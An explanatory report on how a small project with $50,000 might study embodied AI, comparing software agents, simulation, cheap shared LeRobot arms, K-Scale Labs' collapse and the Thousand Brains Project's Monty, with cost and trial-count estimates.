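Volunteers can easily share software. Someone in Oslo can download a program written in Nairobi, run it that evening and send back a correction that everyone else can have by morning. Robots are harder to share because somebody has to buy, assemble and repair each one. Two robot arms built from the same parts list may also behave differently, since motors vary and people mount their cameras at different angles.

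Software experiments can be hard to reproduce too. If an agent depends on a company's closed model, the company may change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the result. A project can avoid this by using open models and keeping copies of the files.

### Four ways to spend $50,000

A project with $50,000 could choose any of these strategies:

- work only on software agents
- give its system a simulated body
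- send cheap robots to volunteers and pool their data
- build a software core now and connect it later to robots that other people have built

Software agents aren't always cheap. In the TasteVal experiments, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a research task cost $282 on average, so $50,000 would pay for 177 attempts. Distinguishing an 80 per cent success rate from 85 per cent takes 1,800 attempts, which the budget would cover only if each cost less than $28. Small models on short tasks cost much less. At ten cents an attempt, $50,000 would pay for 277 such comparisons.

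Training a simulated robot to walk costs very little. At *nanoG1*'s price of 17 cents per training run, $50,000 would pay for about 294,000 runs. That is roughly $10 an hour for one graphics processor, so the budget would cover about 4,800 hours. Training a robot to handle objects takes far more computing. *VIRAL* trained its humanoid's camera-based policy on 64 graphics processors, and at the same hourly price the whole budget would keep 64 running for about three days.

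The parts for an SO-101, a small open-source robot arm, cost around $200, according to Bild's *LeLab Is Hugging Face’s New Browser-Based GUI for the LeRobot Ecosystem*. Suppose 25 volunteers each receive a $1,000 kit of two arms (one to steer and one to do the work), cameras and spare parts, and use their own computers. That leaves $25,000 for training and replacements. If each volunteer runs two-minute trials for five hours a week, the group completes 3,750 trials a week, enough for two of the 1,800-trial comparisons. But this depends on free labour. Paying the volunteers $20 an hour would cost $2,500 a week and use up the remaining money in ten weeks.

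A project that builds a software core could spend $45,000 on software and keep $5,000 for robot tests. When GPT-6 Astra steered a real two-armed robot in October 2026, each attempt cost about $5, so $5,000 would pay for about 1,000 attempts if somebody lent the project a robot.

| Strategy | What $50,000 buys | Time for one round | What it could discover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software agents | 177 long research attempts, or 500,000 at ten cents | Minutes to days | Better planning, memory and learning on tasks a program can check |
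| Simulated bodies | About 4,800 hours on one graphics processor | A minute for walking, days for hands | How sensing and moving affect what a system learns |
| Cheap shared robots | 25 two-arm stations and $25,000 for running them | Several days | What real contact adds, and whether skills carry over between slightly different robots |
| Software core, robots later | $45,000 of software work and 1,000 attempts on a borrowed robot | As for software, then days | Whether abilities learned without a body help to control one |

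Software and simulation are clearly cheaper and faster than robots for answering most questions, but finding out how a real rubber fingertip grips a wet glass requires a physical test.

### LeRobot and the $200 arm

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs the largest effort to make cheap robots useful for research. Its free library, LeRobot, covers everything from steering an arm to recording examples and training a policy. The paper *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of about €550 for a pair of the small robot arms. An ALOHA station costs about 38 times as much.

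By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format, and more than half of the datasets came from the SO-101 or its predecessor, the SO-100. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the number of robotics datasets of all kinds rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025. Robotics is now the site's largest dataset category, while text generation has around 5,000 datasets.

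The collection is smaller than these counts suggest, because most of the datasets are tiny. Cadene and colleagues list 9,126 datasets from the two cheap arms, containing 136,809 recorded attempts, an average of 15 per dataset. The 588 datasets from the Panda, an expensive laboratory arm, average almost 1,600 attempts. ACT, a popular small policy, needs about 50 demonstrations to learn one task well, so the average hobbyist dataset is too small even for that. ACT also has to be retrained whenever conditions change, such as when someone moves the camera.

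Large open models help make up for small datasets because they have already learned from other people's data. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes several that were added in the July release. MolmoAct2, from the Allen Institute for AI, can control an SO-101 without further training. It needs about 12 gigabytes of graphics memory to run and 24 to adapt to a new task, which a single high-end gaming card can provide. EVO1 is smaller, with 770 million parameters. The release also includes a 450-million-parameter model based on the Toyota researchers' recipe, and GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's open model for many kinds of robot.

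The same release makes it easier to learn from failures. A volunteer watches the robot and presses a key or a foot pedal when it goes wrong. They then take over with the second arm, record the correction and hand control back. LeRobot labels the corrected part for the next round of training. Another model scores recordings from the video and the written instruction.

Contributors without a robot arm can use LeRobot's nine families of simulated tests. One, RoboCasa365, has 365 household tasks in 2,500 different kitchens. AgiBot has also opened its Genie Sim platform, and Yin and colleagues say the release includes more than 10,000 hours of simulated recordings and 100,000 test scenarios. If a project collected its own data, 25 volunteers each recording five hours a week would need 80 weeks to reach 10,000 hours.

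### Pooling results from arms that differ

Cadene and colleagues warn that small differences in code can change the results of machine learning experiments, and that differences between robots make this worse. *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* therefore argues that credible research needs open code and hardware that is open from the circuit board up. Open designs help people build the same robot, though individual copies can still behave differently.

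A project can reduce the problem by planning its tests well. Suppose 20 volunteers compare two policies, and the success rate of any given policy varies from one arm to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If ten volunteers test the old policy and the other ten test the new one, the differences between arms alone give the comparison a standard error of

10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

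An improvement of 5 points would be almost impossible to detect if each volunteer tested only one policy, however many trials they ran. Having every volunteer test both policies in random order cancels out most of the difference between robot arms, because a loose motor harms both policies. The RoboArena evaluators also ran the two policies they were comparing on the same robot.

Variation between arms can be useful. A policy that works on 20 slightly different home-built arms has passed a test that a single laboratory can't easily run. Shared cheap robots are therefore better for testing whether a skill is robust than for measuring small gains.

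### K-Scale Labs

K-Scale Labs, a start-up in California, tried to make low-cost, open humanoids, as LeRobot does with arms. Its founder, Benjamin Bolte, wrote in *Launch HN* (2025) that he had wanted a humanoid to experiment with, but the cheapest cost over $50,000. He thought he could build one from off-the-shelf parts for about $10,000. The company made its hardware designs accessible and wrote K-Sim, a library for training humanoids in simulation.

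K-Scale had more trouble raising money than finding customers. The event page for Mo's *Your Personal Open-Source Humanoid Robot for $8,999*, a talk by a K-Scale employee, reports more than 130 advance orders worth $2 million. The company had delivered five robots to customers by October 2025 and closed the next month. According to a 2025 report by the Taiwanese outlet Anue, K-Scale had raised about $4 million in February but was down to about $400,000, and it had failed to raise another $10 million to $15 million. It returned the deposits.

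Rui Xu, who ran K-Scale's operations, gives a frank account in *6 lessons I learned watching a robotics startup die from the inside* (Xu, 2026). Xu thinks the biggest mistake was getting stuck on walking, a problem the whole team had underestimated. It took months, during which investors lost interest and competitors showed working robots.

Other researchers were training humanoids to walk in 15 minutes by December 2025, but they used finished robots from Unitree and Booster, while K-Scale was still developing its own. Xu writes that a single motor unit slightly out of specification can make a humanoid walk badly or fall. No standard parts list for a humanoid existed, and a unit might cost $800 or $2,400 depending on the manufacturer.

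Some of the trouble came from too much faith in AI. The team spent a long time debating whether to fit end stops, pieces of metal that keep a joint from damaging itself by turning too far. Opponents said that the policy should learn the limits and that end stops added cost and weight. Xu points out that end stops are there for when software fails. Engineers under pressure from unrealistic deadlines also fitted sensors without calibrating them and used AI-written code without proper review. The resulting failures took up more time than the shortcuts had saved.

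K-Scale had full-time staff and about 80 times the budget considered here, so its failure is strong evidence against trying to design and sell a humanoid on this budget. It is much weaker evidence against buying a standard arm. K-Scale released its intellectual property after closing, so others can still build on its work.

Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) describes a cheaper way to open up humanoid hardware. The company publishes designs for a pair of robot legs that people can 3D-print and assemble from about $2,500 of parts, so it doesn't have to run a factory or fill orders. When a printed part breaks, the owner can print another. In theory, $50,000 would buy parts for 20 pairs. But the robot was still experimental in May 2026, when its developers showed an early policy for standing. Builders also have to do the wiring, calibration and safety checks themselves.

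### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project can study how a machine learns by sensing and moving without building a robot. Numenta, a company that develops AI based on neuroscience, started the project and made it a separate non-profit in January 2025. The Gates Foundation provides part of its funding, according to the project's *tbp.monty*.

The project follows a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. In this theory, the neocortex consists of thousands of similar units, called cortical columns, and each one learns models of whole objects through movement. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a plan to build a general system from software versions of these units. The developers want the system eventually to handle language and abstract ideas with the same method it uses for objects. They reject the more common approach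 of training a model on internet text first and adding movement afterwards.

Their first system, Monty, recognises an object rather as a person recognises a mug by running one finger over it. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, explain the steps:

1. A sensor looks at a small patch of the object and reports its position, the direction the surface faces, how it curves and its colour.
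2. A learning module lists possible explanations. Each combines an object, a rotation and a place on the object where the sensor might be.
3. The sensor moves, and the module works out where it should now be under each explanation.
4. If the new patch matches what the module has stored for that place, the explanation gains evidence. If the shape doesn't match, it loses evidence. A wrong colour never counts against it.
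5. Monty stops when one explanation is far enough ahead of the rest, or after a set number of steps.

The third step uses a short formula:

new place = old place + R⁻¹v

Here v is the sensor's movement and R is the object's rotation under a given explanation. R⁻¹ converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. Moving right should bring the sensor to a mug's handle if the handle is on the right, but to a smooth side if the mug faces the other way. One movement can therefore distinguish between two explanations that fitted the first patch equally well. Monty can reach an answer sooner by combining votes from several learning modules, each sensing a different patch.

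Leadholm and colleagues usually taught Monty an object by showing it in 14 rotations, each labelled with the object's name and orientation. They report that Monty could then recognise household objects in rotations it had never seen, detect symmetry and learn new objects without overwriting old ones. Monty stores a feature at a location in one step, so learning needs little computing. These abilities are useful, and ordinary neural networks struggle with some of them. But recognising household objects is a long way from general intelligence, and the researchers themselves call Monty "nascent".

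The project relies heavily on simulation. Monty's tests on household objects used virtual sensors, and in early 2026 the team began moving it from one simulator, Habitat, to another, MuJoCo. Thousand Brains Project's *2026/03* (2026) shows Monty running in MuJoCo. By the end of the quarter the team had a working prototype and had merged 197 sets of code changes, according to Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026). It had also finished a code repository for work with ultrasound.

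Simulation suits what Monty does now. To recognise a mug by its shape, Monty needs accurate geometry, which simulators provide easily, but not accurate friction. It will need accurate friction too if it has to pick the mug up. In the Thousand Brains Project's *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay, the project's director, accepts that many future uses will need robots that aren't accessible to everyone. Another participant points out that anyone can rent even a very expensive server by the hour, while production lines and supply chains are out of most people's reach.

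The Thousand Brains Project is good evidence that a small group can study learning through movement without owning many robots. Its published tests are about objects, so they don't yet show that such learning leads to abstract thought.

### Connecting a software core to other people's robots

Goertzel's Hyperon project comes closest to building a software core first. Goertzel plans to leave robotics and other applications to joint ventures, while a foundation looks after the open code. Partners would presumably supply the robots. The core developers would then not have to write new connecting software for each change of body, as OpenCog's developers did.

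Connecting to a robot is also getting easier. *2026 Expo Events* (2026), from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a system that lets AI agents control 35 simulated robot models, including arms, humanoids and four-legged machines. It supports 18 families of robot policies through one interface, and programs can move from a simulator to a real robot without code changes. A small project could use an interface like this to test its core on many virtual bodies before asking to borrow a real one.

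A program that can run on every robot may still work poorly on some. Google's small on-device model, for instance, needed new examples for each unfamiliar robot and still often failed. The core's developers should therefore expect to spend some of their robot budget adapting it to new robots.

The developers of the Thousand Brains Project would raise the more fundamental objection that if sensing and movement have to shape every part of a mind, a core built without them may need rebuilding when a robot is added. Results from 2026 count against this so far, because general models learned to control robots after acquiring most of their abilities. But those models are huge, and nobody knows whether a small core with a different design would adapt as well. A project can test this by connecting its core to a simple simulated body every few months, starting well before the design is fixed.

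### Is there more room in robotics?

The best objection to starting with software is that a small project can't match the large laboratories there either. Even at a dollar an hour for each of its 10,000 agents, OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes equations would have cost $880,000. Hugging Face agrees that the gap in computing power still limits what open projects can do.

Leading agents improve so quickly that if a small team spent a year making a general software agent twice as good, the result would probably still be worse than a newer commercial model. The team might get more lasting results from a year's work in a field with fewer people.

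This is a strong argument against competing with the large laboratories on their own benchmarks. It is a weaker argument for robots, because robotics has become crowded too. Investors put roughly $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, up from $1.4 billion the year before, according to State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids*. Open projects also have far less data. Even if every shared recording from the SO-100 and SO-101 lasted a full minute, the total would be about 2,300 hours, while Generalist trained one model on more than 500,000 hours.

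Software projects can also make more use than robot projects can of models released by better-funded companies. Between 2022 and 2025, independent developers' share of Hugging Face model downloads rose from 17 to 39 per cent. These developers mostly adapted large open models and made them easier to run, which costs far less than training one. Open robot models help in some of the same ways, but users still have to test whether each one works on their own robot arm.

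A small project should therefore look for a neglected question, whether or not the answer involves a body. Monty and Hyperon both pursue such questions. Goertzel argues that large companies avoid designs like Hyperon's because they have many parts and are useful only when all the parts work together. That may be true, but such a design is also a serious risk for a project with little money, which could work for years without knowing whether its approach is right. A neglected question is more suitable if a cheap experiment can answer it within weeks.

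### When to buy a robot

Some of those questions need robots. In Sacra's interview *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia, whose company makes robots, says that developers are in "a try everything mode" and don't yet know which one or two extra senses would make robot models reliable. Touch is an obvious candidate, and simulators model it poorly.

A small team could test whether touch sensing helps a robot handle objects. The team would fit touch sensors to the fingertips of a cheap arm and train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with the touch readings and one without. Both policies would run with the sensors attached, so that their weight and shape couldn't explain a difference. The team would then alternate between the policies on a job that depends on contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket. About 200 trials per policy, or 13 hours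 of robot time, would normally be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 80 to 90 per cent. Other groups could repeat the test with the same model of arm.

It also makes sense to buy an arm to check simulation results. NVIDIA's *LeRobot* says accurate simulation models of the SO-101 are available, so contributors can do most of their work in simulation and test only the best policies on the physical arm. One or two arms may be enough. The project should buy a standard arm that contributors elsewhere can also get, make one person responsible for repairs, and set money aside for broken motors.

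A project on this budget should leave claims of near-perfect reliability to companies with large fleets. If a robot completes n trials without failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that it succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time would therefore take about 30,000 trials without failure, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each.
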